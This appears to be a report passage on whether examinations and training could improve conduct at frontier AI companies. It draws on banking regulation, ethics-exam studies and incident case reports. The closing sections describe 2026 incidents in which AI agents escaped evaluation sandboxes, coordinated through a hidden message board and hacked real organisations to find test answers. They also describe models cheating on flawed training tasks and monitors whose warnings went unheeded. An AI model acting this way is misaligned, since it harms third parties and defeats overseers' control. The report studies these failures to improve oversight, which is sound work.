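The Financial Conduct Authority reviewed the banks' progress in 2019 and found that they had taken the regime seriously and that senior managers were clearer about their responsibilities. But many firms couldn't explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business, and they hadn't adapted their training enough to particular jobs. The threat of personal penalties evidently hadn't given everyone a working knowledge of the rules. A few scenario questions written for each job would have exposed the problem.

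The Prudential Regulation Authority published its own evaluation of the regime in 2020, based largely on surveys and interviews. Nearly all the firms that responded thought the regime had improved behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were reporting on themselves to their supervisor. The evaluation also had no comparable group of banks outside the regime, and banks were adapting to many other new rules after the crisis.

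Firms have complained more about the paperwork and slow approvals. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes intended to halve the burden. The Treasury wanted to take the certification rules out of the statute so that the regulators could replace them with lighter ones. It kept the principle that senior managers should answer for their own areas, which suggests that the government wanted to preserve individual responsibility even while trying to cut regulation.

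### The proposal for a "FINRA for AI"

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States set up an AI standards body modelled on FINRA. As with FINRA, the industry would pay for the body and the government would oversee it. The body would test models, but Hassabis doesn't propose that it examine chief executives, as FINRA does.

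The body would set benchmarks, and any organisation whose model scored high enough would become a "Frontier Lab". At first the labs would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and signs of deception, and the body would update them perhaps every quarter. If the risks became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

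Hassabis's only proposal about individuals is that labs should be encouraged to adopt good practices, including "vetting key personnel". He doesn't explain what the vetting would involve, but it appears next to cybersecurity in his list, so he may mean background checks to find people who might steal or sabotage a model, rather than people who misunderstand the safety framework. The labs would do the vetting themselves. His plan would therefore adopt FINRA's oversight of firms and extend it to their products, but leave out its examination of individuals.

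The idea quickly gained support. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed it. Within three days, Bloomberg was reporting that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. That plan, too, called for a body to vet the safety of models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Hassabis told Axios that he hoped his proposed body would be operating by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

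Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release from the start. The two chief executives disagree about how much power the government should have, but both based their proposals on organizations that test individuals and left those tests out.

A body like the one Hassabis wants could add examinations later. It would already know which companies to cover and have industry funding and technical experts to write the questions. It would still need authority over individuals, which FINRA has because nobody can work as a principal without registering. Without that authority, it could publish an executive's failure or refuse to test her company's models, but it couldn't remove her from her post.

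In September the White House and six technology companies agreed on a voluntary accord instead. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on the models, internal teams to check those controls, outside auditors, and a committee of independent directors to review the audits and enforce repairs. The directors would be obvious candidates for an examination, since they would have to understand the audit reports well enough to challenge the executives, but the accord doesn't require one. After a meeting in December, the companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The companies could use those standards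 to require a test for the people who run the controls, although the accord doesn't oblige them to.

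## Studies of whether examinations and mandatory training change conduct

People who have passed a professional examination have usually also had months of training, a supervisor and a career to protect, so it is hard to tell how much of their good behaviour comes from the examination. The best attempt to find out is a study of American investment advisers, which was possible only because regulators changed the advisers' examination in 2010. Controlled experiments on workplace training and codes of ethics have mostly had less encouraging results.

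### The investment advisers' examination

American securities representatives who want to sell investment advice must pass further examinations, such as the Series 66, which the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA) designs and FINRA administers. Until the end of 2009, rules and ethics made up 80% of the Series 66. Candidates had to know which fees they could charge, what records to keep, when they could hold a client's money, and what it meant to put the client's interests before their own. After calls for more technical training, the regulators cut this share to 50%. The rest now covers material such as debt-to-equity ratios and internal rates of return, which NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011) lists.

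Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, studied whether advisers who had passed the older version behaved better afterwards. Their data covered nearly 1.2 million representatives and advisers at US brokerage firms between 2007 and 2017. They compared advisers with the same employer in the same place and year, for example one who had passed in 2009 and an office colleague who had passed in 2010, and adjusted for differences such as experience.

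The advisers who had passed the older examination were one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct in any given year afterward than those who had passed the newer one (Sutherland, 2020, *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*). Recorded misconduct ranges from failing to tell a customer about an investment's risks to forging signatures and stealing. About 8% of the industry's representatives and advisers have some misconduct on their records.

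Kowaleski and colleagues observed what advisers did in their jobs, sometimes years after the examination. Their study is therefore direct evidence about action, the second-to-last link in the chain from reading a document to a company changing course. They didn't measure how much the advisers had understood or remembered, so the improvement could have come through several of the earlier links.

The researchers conclude that the older examination changed advisers' sense of what was acceptable. They think better knowledge of the rules, the simplest explanation, is not enough, because they found a similar pattern for fraud and theft, and nobody needs an examination to learn that theft is wrong. In MIT Sloan's press release *Can ethics be taught?* (2019), Sutherland suggests that ethics training makes advisers value their reputations more and makes misconduct psychologically harder. People who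 spend weeks studying the rules may also learn how regulators punish those who break them, and fear of punishment would reduce fraud and theft too.

The effect was strongest among the least experienced advisers. The researchers call this "priming", meaning that an early encounter with the rules prepares people to behave well later. Advisers with misconduct on their records changed little or not at all, and the examination mattered less at firms where misconduct was common. A frontier company might therefore gain more from examining newly hired engineers than from examining a chief executive with twenty years in the industry. It might gain very little from examining either if its managers already treated the safety framework as an obstacle.

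Advisers who had passed the older examination were also more likely to leave an employer involved in misconduct. Many advisers left Wells Fargo after the public learned in 2016 that the bank had opened millions of fake accounts, and this group was the most likely to leave. According to Walsh's article for MIT's business school, *Can ethics be taught?*, they were 6.5% more likely across the industry to leave firms that would later have major scandals. The difference is small. If 10% of other advisers left such a firm, about 10.7% of this group would.

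Such departures predicted a scandal the following year. Outsiders who monitor AI companies might treat resignations as a warning. But an examination that encouraged a frontier company's most scrupulous engineers to resign could make the company less safe, because fewer people would be left to object to a dangerous release.

### How far the adviser study can be trusted

Both groups of advisers had passed an examination, so the comparison measures the effect of including more or fewer questions about rules and ethics. Introducing a profession's first examination might have a larger or smaller effect. The two groups also qualified at different times. Everyone who took the older version passed before 2010, many probably during the financial crisis, and people who start advising clients in a crash may stay more careful than others. Adjusting for experience and comparing colleagues in the same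 year reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The researchers could count only recorded misconduct. Several state and federal regulators share supervision of American financial advisers, and Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025) point out that most earlier research looked at a single group of advisers. Someone who left a brokerage to sell insurance might cheat customers there without adding to her record as a broker. An AI examination would be even harder to evaluate, because no public database records which engineers ignored a safety rule.

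Hafrey, who teaches leadership and ethics at MIT Sloan, told Walsh he was delighted with the results. He thought they could be a model for other kinds of business if other researchers could reproduce them.

Kowaleski and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the advice. Sutherland allows that the extra technical questions may have led to better recommendations, which would benefit clients. Anyone writing an examination for AI engineers would face the same trade-off. Every question about a duty to report takes the place of one about how to interpret a test for dangerous capabilities, and an engineer who can't interpret the test may not realise she has anything to report.

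### Phishing training in a hospital system

Phishing emails trick people into opening harmful links or giving away passwords. They are useful for studying training because an employer can send harmless imitations and count who falls for them. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, were sent these imitations over eight months. The employees included doctors, nurses and administrators.

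The hospital randomly divided them into five groups of roughly 3,950. In the control group, anyone who clicked on the link in a fake email saw an ordinary error message. Anyone who clicked in the other four groups learned that the email had been a test and received training. Two groups got general advice, one as a page to read and the other as a series of questions. The remaining two got the same formats with advice about the email that had just fooled them.

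The training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5% (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). The odds are the chance that an employee clicks divided by the chance that they don't. If 20% of untrained employees click, their odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Reducing those odds by 9.5% gives about 0.226, which means 18.5% of trained employees click. Across all the emails in the trial, the average difference in click rates was 1.7 percentage points.

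The content of the email mattered far more than the training, as these examples show.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The trial measured whether people recognised a danger during ordinary work and acted correctly. Training helped with the crude email about a login account but not with the convincing one about vacations. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked on at least one of the emails, and hundreds of people who had avoided the first seven fell for the eighth. A single realistic exercise is therefore a poor way to decide who can be trusted. An examiner who gave an AI engineer one scenario would learn little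 about how she would handle others.

Every employee also had to take a yearly security course with videos and short quizzes. This is closer to an examination requirement, but Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken the course and whether they clicked. Those who had finished it within the past month did no better than those who had last taken it over a year before. This evidence is weaker because the hospital hadn't randomised the timing of the course. The researchers also compared recent training only with older training, so they would have missed a benefit that lasted for years. They expected any benefit to fade because earlier research had found that it did.

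People may have learned little from the training pages shown after a fake email because they didn't read them. More than half the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who completed a session with questions had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later fake email than those who were offered one but didn't finish it. Ho and colleagues suggest that answering questions may teach people more than reading does, though they acknowledge that more careful people may have been more likely to finish.

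They doubt that this selection explains everything, because people who completed the pages without questions did no better than those who didn't complete them. This is a reasonable argument to some extent, but answering every question takes more patience than clicking a button at the bottom of a page, so the people who answered them may have been unusually careful to begin with.

An examination would prevent staff from just closing the page. The hospital had also promised employees that their results wouldn't affect their jobs, whereas an examination requirement would make their jobs depend on them. The trial is therefore better evidence against training that people can click through than against a serious test. It still gives a reason to doubt that someone who knows the right answer will recognise the problem while busy at work.

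### An earlier trial with a worse result

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) studied a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months from July 2019, 14,773 of them received imitation phishing emails. Some of those who fell for one, for instance by entering a password, saw a page that explained their mistake and offered a video and quizzes, all of them optional. Employees who received this training were more likely to fall for later emails than those who didn't.

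One possible reason, according to Lain and colleagues, is that the training falsely reassured people that the company's security would protect them. Managers at a frontier company could make a similar mistake by taking a high pass rate as proof that the risks were under control.

The company had more success with measures that didn't depend on employees' memory. Warnings above suspicious emails made people less likely to fall for them, and detailed warnings worked no better than short ones. The company also added a button for reporting suspicious emails. Enough employees used it that new attacks could be detected within minutes, and they kept using it throughout the study.

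A frontier AI company could copy both ideas by displaying the relevant threshold beside any test result that came close to it, with a button for alerting the people responsible. This would work even if engineers didn't remember the policy, but someone would have to decide in advance which results should trigger the warning.

Ho and colleagues describe a later, smaller study by Lain's team in which training did reduce failures slightly, but employees who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again did just as well. If the same is true of examinations, much of their benefit might come from the reminder that the company takes the subject seriously, and relatively little from the questions.

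### Software developers and a code of ethics

Releasing an unsafe product may be a deliberate choice, unlike clicking on a bad link, which is usually a mistake. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) studied deliberate choices in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, the experiment Hadley cites in her discussion of licensing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer and to choose what to do in eleven difficult situations.

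The researchers told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the Association for Computing Machinery's code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version of the code with access to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly in any of the situations, for either students or professionals. Excluding students who had barely looked at the background material didn't change the result.

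One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cut emissions only during official tests. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics (43%) would write software to evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't see it (38%). Chance could easily explain that gap, but it could also hide a real benefit, because an experiment with about fifty people in each group would miss a difference of fifteen percentage points more often than it would detect one.

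The Volkswagen story may have had more influence than the code. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked whether they recognised any news stories, and none of them would write the software, compared with twelve of the other 44. The researchers didn't randomly assign who knew the story, so students who followed such news may already have been more cautious. The result is still a reason to include incident reports in an examination alongside the safety framework, since a report shows what happened when somebody broke the rule.

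McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do, which is a step between recognising a problem and acting on it. The participants had no real manager or deadline, so the setting was easier than a workplace, but they also didn't have to study the code or pass a test on it. In other fields, several experiments found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code in front of them, while others found no effect.

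### What testing does for memory

Taking a test can help people remember what it covers. In a 2006 experiment by the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read short passages, then either reread them or tried to write down what they could recall. The students who reread the passages remembered more after five minutes, but those who had tested themselves remembered more after two days and after a week.

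Psychologists call this retrieval practice, and they have found the same benefit with many kinds of material. In 2009, Douglas Larsen and colleagues tried it with doctors in training, who took repeated tests on one neurological condition and reread material on another. About six months later, the doctors remembered more about the condition they had been tested on. This suggests that the method works for busy professionals as well as for students.

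People forget security training quickly without such practice. In the earlier research that Ho and colleagues review, employees and students scored higher on security quizzes immediately after a course. Four or five months later, they did no better than before it, and in one study the benefit disappeared within a month. If a frontier company held an examination every January, most of the benefit might be gone by June. Short tests every few weeks would probably help staff remember more, and they could cover each new version of the safety framework.

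These experiments concern only the memory link. In the earlier illustration, where each of the seven links holds nine times in ten, perfect memory would raise the chance that the whole chain holds from 48% to 53%. Staff can also look up the details of a policy when they have time, so memory matters most when they are short of time or need to remember that a rule exists in order to look for it.

### Safety training in hazardous workplaces

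Researchers on industrial safety have studied whether trained workers have fewer injuries. In an influential 2006 review, Michael Burke and colleagues combined several decades of studies and sorted the training by how much it engaged the workers. Lectures, pamphlets and videos ranked lowest, programmes with feedback ranked in the middle, and hands-on practice, in which workers tried a task and discussed it with the trainer, ranked highest. They concluded that workers learned more from more engaging training and had fewer accidents, illnesses and injuries after it.

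Lynda Robson and colleagues (2012) found strong evidence that training improved how workers behaved, such as whether they used protective equipment or lifted loads correctly, but not enough evidence that it reduced injuries or illness. They also did not find enough evidence that a single session of highly engaging training changed behaviour more than a less engaging one.

The reviews differ largely because they accepted different kinds of evidence. Burke and colleagues included many non-randomised studies, which gave them more data on injuries. But a company that pays for practical training may also repair its machines and supervise people better, so some of the fall in injuries could be due to those changes. Robson and colleagues accepted only randomised trials, which avoid this problem. Few of these trials compared engaging methods with dull ones or followed workers long enough to count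 injuries, so the absence of a clear effect doesn't mean there is none.

Injuries are also hard to study because they are uncommon. Suppose two workers in every 100 have a serious injury in a year, and training reduces that number by a quarter, to 1.5. A trial would need roughly 11,000 workers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of behaviour can be much smaller, since researchers can watch each worker do a risky task many times.

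A frontier company has too few people in the relevant jobs for a trial of that size, so a trial there would have to measure behaviour, such as how quickly staff report a suspicious result.

In a later review, from 2011, Burke and colleagues found that engaging training had its greatest advantage when the hazard was severe, such as an explosion or exposure to a dangerous substance. They thought dread made people take the practice seriously. Many AI researchers dread the technology they are building, so the finding may apply to them. But chemical plant workers know what an explosion is, whereas AI researchers disagree about what an AI catastrophe would look like and whether it will happen.

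These studies evaluated training, and the trainers didn't necessarily test anyone or remove those who failed. The results support realistic exercises as preparation for an examination more than they support the examination itself.

### Licensing, quality and prices

Economists have tested the accusation of protectionism, which Sharma tries to answer, by measuring how licences affect prices, pay and the quality of work.

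The evidence on prices and pay is fairly consistent. American accountants once needed a separate licence for each state where they offered services, until a regulatory change let them work across state lines with one. *Essays on financial gatekeeper regulation* (Vetter, 2020), a thesis that includes work with Stefano Cascino and Ane Tamayo, reports that these accountants' wages and the prices of their services fell after the change. The old rules had evidently protected local accountants from competition.

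The effect on quality is less predictable. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) compared the teeth of new US Air Force recruits from different states. Recruits from states that made it harder to become a dentist didn't have healthier teeth, although dentists in those states charged more. Joshua Angrist and Jonathan Guryan (2008) found that teachers' pay rose in states that required them to pass a test, but found no sign that those states attracted better-qualified teachers.

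D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) found better results from licensing midwives in the early twentieth-century United States, where fewer mothers died after states began to require a licence. Many midwives then had little or no formal training, and basic hygiene could save a woman's life. The dentists in the Air Force study, by contrast, had all completed a long professional education, whichever state they worked in.

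The comparison suggests that a licence helps most where many people lack simple knowledge that prevents serious harm. Frontier engineers may not have read their company's safety framework, even though they are highly educated. Even an easy test could be valuable if most of them have never opened it. But if most of them know it well and the problem is the release schedule, a licence would add expense and perhaps very little safety.

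Rules about quality can also drive out the wrong people. Vetter studied what happened when accounting firms had to submit to peer review, in which accountants check each other's work. Fewer accountants set up their own firms, and more of those with their own firms left the market. Firms offering poor service weren't especially likely to leave. The departures were concentrated among young women who ran their own practices.

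OpenAI and Anthropic could easily afford to train and examine their staff, so this cost would matter more for the small organisations that test these companies' models. A regulator that required every outside evaluator to hold an expensive licence could reduce the number of independent checks. Subsidising the examination or letting evaluators work while they waited to take it might prevent this.

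Most of these studies measure the effects of a licence as a whole, including the required education, the fees and the threat of losing the right to work. Angrist and Guryan isolate the effect of the test, but they judge teachers by their qualifications rather than their conduct in class.

### Where the studies agree

Research on memory, security and workplace safety shows that it is easier to improve what people know than what they do, and easier to improve what they do than to show that fewer disasters follow. The main reason to expect more from a test is the advisers' examination, where a change in the questions was associated with a substantial change in conduct.

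The advisers and the hospital employees may have responded so differently because they faced different kinds of decisions. An adviser thinking of forging a signature has time to consider her duty, her reputation and the penalty, whereas an employee clearing her inbox decides in seconds and may not realise that she is making a security decision. Approving a risk report is like the adviser's decision, so an examination that emphasised duties might influence it. Noticing that a routine benchmark result has crossed a threshold is more like spotting a phishing email, for which warnings and practice look more useful.

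The workplace also limits how much a test can change conduct. The ethics questions made less difference at brokerages where misconduct was common, and hospital staff who had other work to do closed the training page. These findings suggest that it is risky to rely on an examination to repair a bad safety culture, though they don't prove that a good culture would make an examination effective.

None of these studies observed staff at a frontier AI company. The most similar participants were the software developers, who answered hypothetical questions in 2018 about ordinary products, and the advisers, who worked under a regulator that could end their careers. AI engineers have no such regulator, so the favourable effect might be smaller for them.

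## Case reports of cheating, accidents and AI incidents

Missile officers, auditors and reactor operators have to pass examinations, but some in each job have later broken important rules. Investigators usually record what happened and why. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published similar accounts after their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using software) broke into other organisations' computers. Such accounts can show whether ignorance caused a particular failure, which a study of thousands of employees usually can't. But they don't show how often examinations work, because nobody investigates accidents that well-trained operators prevented.

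### Missile officers and perfect scores

In January 2014 the US Air Force disclosed that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly written tests, which covered subjects such as launch procedures. Investigators looking into illegal drugs had found test answers in text messages on officers' phones. They eventually implicated nearly a hundred people, about half the launch officers at the base, for cheating or for knowing about it and keeping quiet.

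The pass mark was 90%, and most of the officers could probably have reached it without cheating. When the Air Force retested almost all its launch officers soon after the discovery, including those at its two other missile bases, about 96% passed. But investigators found that commanders used the monthly scores to help decide whom to promote, so an officer with 95% could fall behind colleagues with 100%. Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, called it a terrible irony that the officers had cheated because they felt they needed a perfect score, not because they needed to cheat to pass.

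Lack of knowledge was therefore not the main cause. But the cheating made it harder to identify the officers who did lack it, because a commander couldn't tell whether an officer with a perfect score knew the procedures or had help from a friend. A frontier company would risk the same problem if it ranked engineers by their marks on the safety framework or used the marks to set bonuses.

The Air Force removed nine commanders at the base, and the colonel in charge of the missile wing resigned. The nine hadn't taken part in the cheating, but investigators blamed them for poor leadership. The Air Force kept the monthly tests but recorded results only as pass or fail, and officers spent more of their training in simulators. It also offered them extra pay and gave its nuclear forces a higher-ranking commander. It made so many changes at once that nobody can say how much the pass-fail marking helped.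 The affair also doesn't show that the monthly tests did more harm than good, because the officers might have known less without them.

### Auditors who cheated on ethics examinations

In June 2022 the SEC fined the accounting firm EY $100 million, its largest penalty against an auditor. Between 2017 and 2021, 49 of EY's audit staff had sent or received the answers to an ethics exam that accountants in many US states have to pass to get a licence. Hundreds more had cheated on courses they needed to keep their licences, and others knew about the cheating but didn't report it.

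Many who cheated told EY's investigators that they knew they were breaking the firm's code of conduct. Some said they were too busy with work to study, and others had already failed several times, perhaps because they didn't know the subject well enough. Between 2012 and 2015, more than 200 EY auditors had already used a software fault to pass tests with very few correct answers. Cheating continued even after the firm disciplined people and warned the rest of its staff.

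The SEC also punished EY for its response to an inquiry about cheating. In June 2019, after fining EY's rival KPMG over similar cheating, the SEC asked EY whether it had the same problem. EY implied that it didn't, although an employee had just reported a colleague for sharing answers. EY then investigated and confirmed the cheating, and senior lawyers discussed it with management, but the firm never corrected its answer. A frontier company that marked its own staff's examinations would also be tempted to hide cheating, since a scandal would embarrass the people who had to report it.

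EY admitted the facts. The examinations stayed in place, and the SEC ordered EY to hire two outside consultants, one to review its policies on ethics and integrity and the other to find out why it hadn't corrected its answer.

EY employed thousands of auditors in the United States, of whom 49 were caught sharing answers to the licensing examination, though others may have done so too. Most of the rest may have studied honestly and learned something. The case is compatible with the study of investment advisers, in which those who had faced more questions on rules and ethics behaved better later. But the advisers took a supervised examination, while EY's auditors could email each other the answers, so their good marks often showed very little about what they knew.

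### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. One of the two reactors was running, and the other was off for refuelling. Following a tip, the agency had learned that control room staff had been sleeping or otherwise neglecting their duties for at least five months, especially on the night shift. Some had played video games or read magazines.

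The licensed operators at Peach Bottom had all passed the NRC's examinations, and they didn't need a course to know that they should stay awake at the controls of a reactor. The NRC found that shift supervisors, who were also licensed, had either known about the behaviour and tolerated it or should have known. The company's senior managers had ignored years of criticism of how they ran the plant. In early 1988 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, called Peach Bottom an embarrassment to the industry and blamed the company's leadership. The chairman and the president left soon afterwards.

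The plant stayed shut for about two years. The company replaced the plant's managers, recruited more operators, and sent the existing ones on a course about attitudes and teamwork. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million and 33 operators up to $1,000 each. In January 1989 it published a policy statement on how it expected people in control rooms to behave.

The remedies did include training, but in conduct, since the operators already knew how the reactor worked. One plant's failure doesn't show that operator licences are useless. Licensing also gave the NRC names, duties and a legal basis for penalties once it knew what was happening. But the NRC learned about the night shift from someone who spoke up, not from the examination.

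### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes several earlier occasions when its staff saw signs of trouble.

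In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. The team also noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responding staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and saw that its agents were using a shared software service as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

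The shared service crashed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, removed the stolen credentials and rebuilt it. But the leaders of the response didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered, even though the team in May and the on-call staff in June had both seen it. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, the agents were back on the internet a day later, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

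Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums up the incident as a failure to notice or act on several warnings. OpenAI largely agrees in a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which says that weak escalation of early warnings contributed to the incident and that some of those warnings should have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI doesn't accuse the on-call staff of breaking a rule. It is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or allow it to restart, which suggests that the earlier rules were missing or vague. If no rule required a responder to stop a run when agents began to send each other messages, she could have passed an examination on every safety document and still given the same advice.

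She did lack some knowledge, though. OpenAI says people hadn't yet understood what the message board and the internet access meant for containment. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*. An examiner can't ask about something that nobody in the company has worked out. A realistic exercise might have helped more, such as one where an agent escapes and the on-call engineer has to decide whether to halt a valuable experiment.

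Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) describes a possible exception. Outside experts argue that the models may have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. If they are right, the company had a relevant rule but failed to see that it applied. An examination with good scenarios might reduce such failures. But deciding whether a model has reached that level requires specialists and evidence, and experts inside and outside the company could know the policy equally well and still disagree.

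The outside investigation doesn't settle what the staff knew. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) deals with what the models did. Redwood Research says the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The sighting in late May came before both periods. The public has only OpenAI's account of what happened to that warning, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing the matter.

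### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. The instructions to the models stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open without either company's knowledge.

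People didn't know that this hacking test wasn't sealed off, and an exam on Anthropic's policies couldn't have given them that information. An engineer may know that such tests have to be sealed off and still wrongly believe that this one is. Anthropic names several measures that could have revealed the mistake, such as checking every route to the internet before a test, watching the logs as it ran, and reading more of the records afterwards.

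In July, Anthropic dated the earliest incident to April. A letter released by Rep. Casar's office points out that this incident went undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply to Congress suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that its first search had missed some of the records, and that a fourth incident had taken place in January, which it found about seven months later, in August. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

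The later assessment also shows that incident reports are difficult to use as examination material, because a company may revise its explanation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which seemed to believe that everything they met was part of a simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and concludes that the models were biased in how they read the evidence and reckless in pursuing the task. A candidate who gave the July explanation in an August examination would have received full marks, although Anthropic soon withdrew it.

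Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) contains the best example of staff mistakes that training might correct. Anthropic trains its models on large numbers of practice tasks, and automated monitors flag tasks that a model could complete by cheating. Human reviewers then decide whether each warning is valid. They sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

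A reviewer might do this because she doesn't understand how models cheat, because the criteria are unclear, or because she has too many warnings to read. Anthropic doesn't say which was most common. It says that by spring its teams were producing practice tasks faster than its systems could check them. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It has since started tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which suggests they were unclear. A short test with examples of real and false alarms would be a sensible addition.

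### The causes the companies give

The companies don't sort their failures into the categories below, and some failures had more than one cause. Placing each failure in a category therefore required judgement about what the company has said.

| Cause | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Staff didn't know a rule | Not given as a cause | Not given as a cause |
| No rule existed, or it was too vague | When to escalate strange behaviour, and who may stop a run | How to check that an outside test is sealed off, and when to dismiss a warning |
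| Technical failure | Unknown flaws in shared software | A connection left open by mistake |
| The company accepted a known risk | Testing without the safeguards that customers' models have | The same, with little else to contain the models |

Both companies had switched off some safeguards to measure everything their models could do. That is a reasonable way to test a dangerous capability as long as the models can't escape the sandbox. Anthropic admits that it had mostly relied on a single layer of defence when it needed several. OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

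OpenAI also knew that models cheat, since it had published research on the problem a decade earlier. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and some of those may be impossible. According to OpenAI, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The people who ran the test probably understood cheating better than almost anyone but underestimated how far a stuck agent would go.

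Neither company says that an employee broke a rule because she hadn't read it, but they might not say so even if it had happened. Anthropic says it follows a "blameless" approach, looking for faults in the system rather than in individuals. This encourages people to report mistakes, but it also makes an investigator less likely to write that somebody hadn't read the policy. Companies also have a reason not to tell the public that their staff don't know the safety rules. OpenAI hasn't published what the team in May knew about reporting procedures, or whether it tried to report what it saw.

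### What the companies changed

Neither company lists new staff training or testing among the remedies in these publications. Most of the changes are technical, such as stronger sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more automatic monitoring. In the months before it discovered the incidents, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It set strict conditions for each team's return to its old work, based on what the team had achieved rather than what its members knew. Anthropic also required every repaired practice task to be "re-certified" before a model could train on it again, but introduced nothing similar for the people who write the tasks.

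Some of the remedies give staff new rules to learn. When OpenAI's monitors raise one of the most serious alarms, they page security and research staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, an engineer on call had to judge whether the evidence was bad enough to stop a run. Engineers on call now need to know, before they are paged, that remaining doubt is enough reason to stop.

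Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to a list of practices, which it says it also follows. Before each test, evaluators should verify that the sandbox has no internet access, confirm that the task is solvable, and state in the instructions which systems the model may attack. If people use such a checklist, they don't have to rely much on memory.

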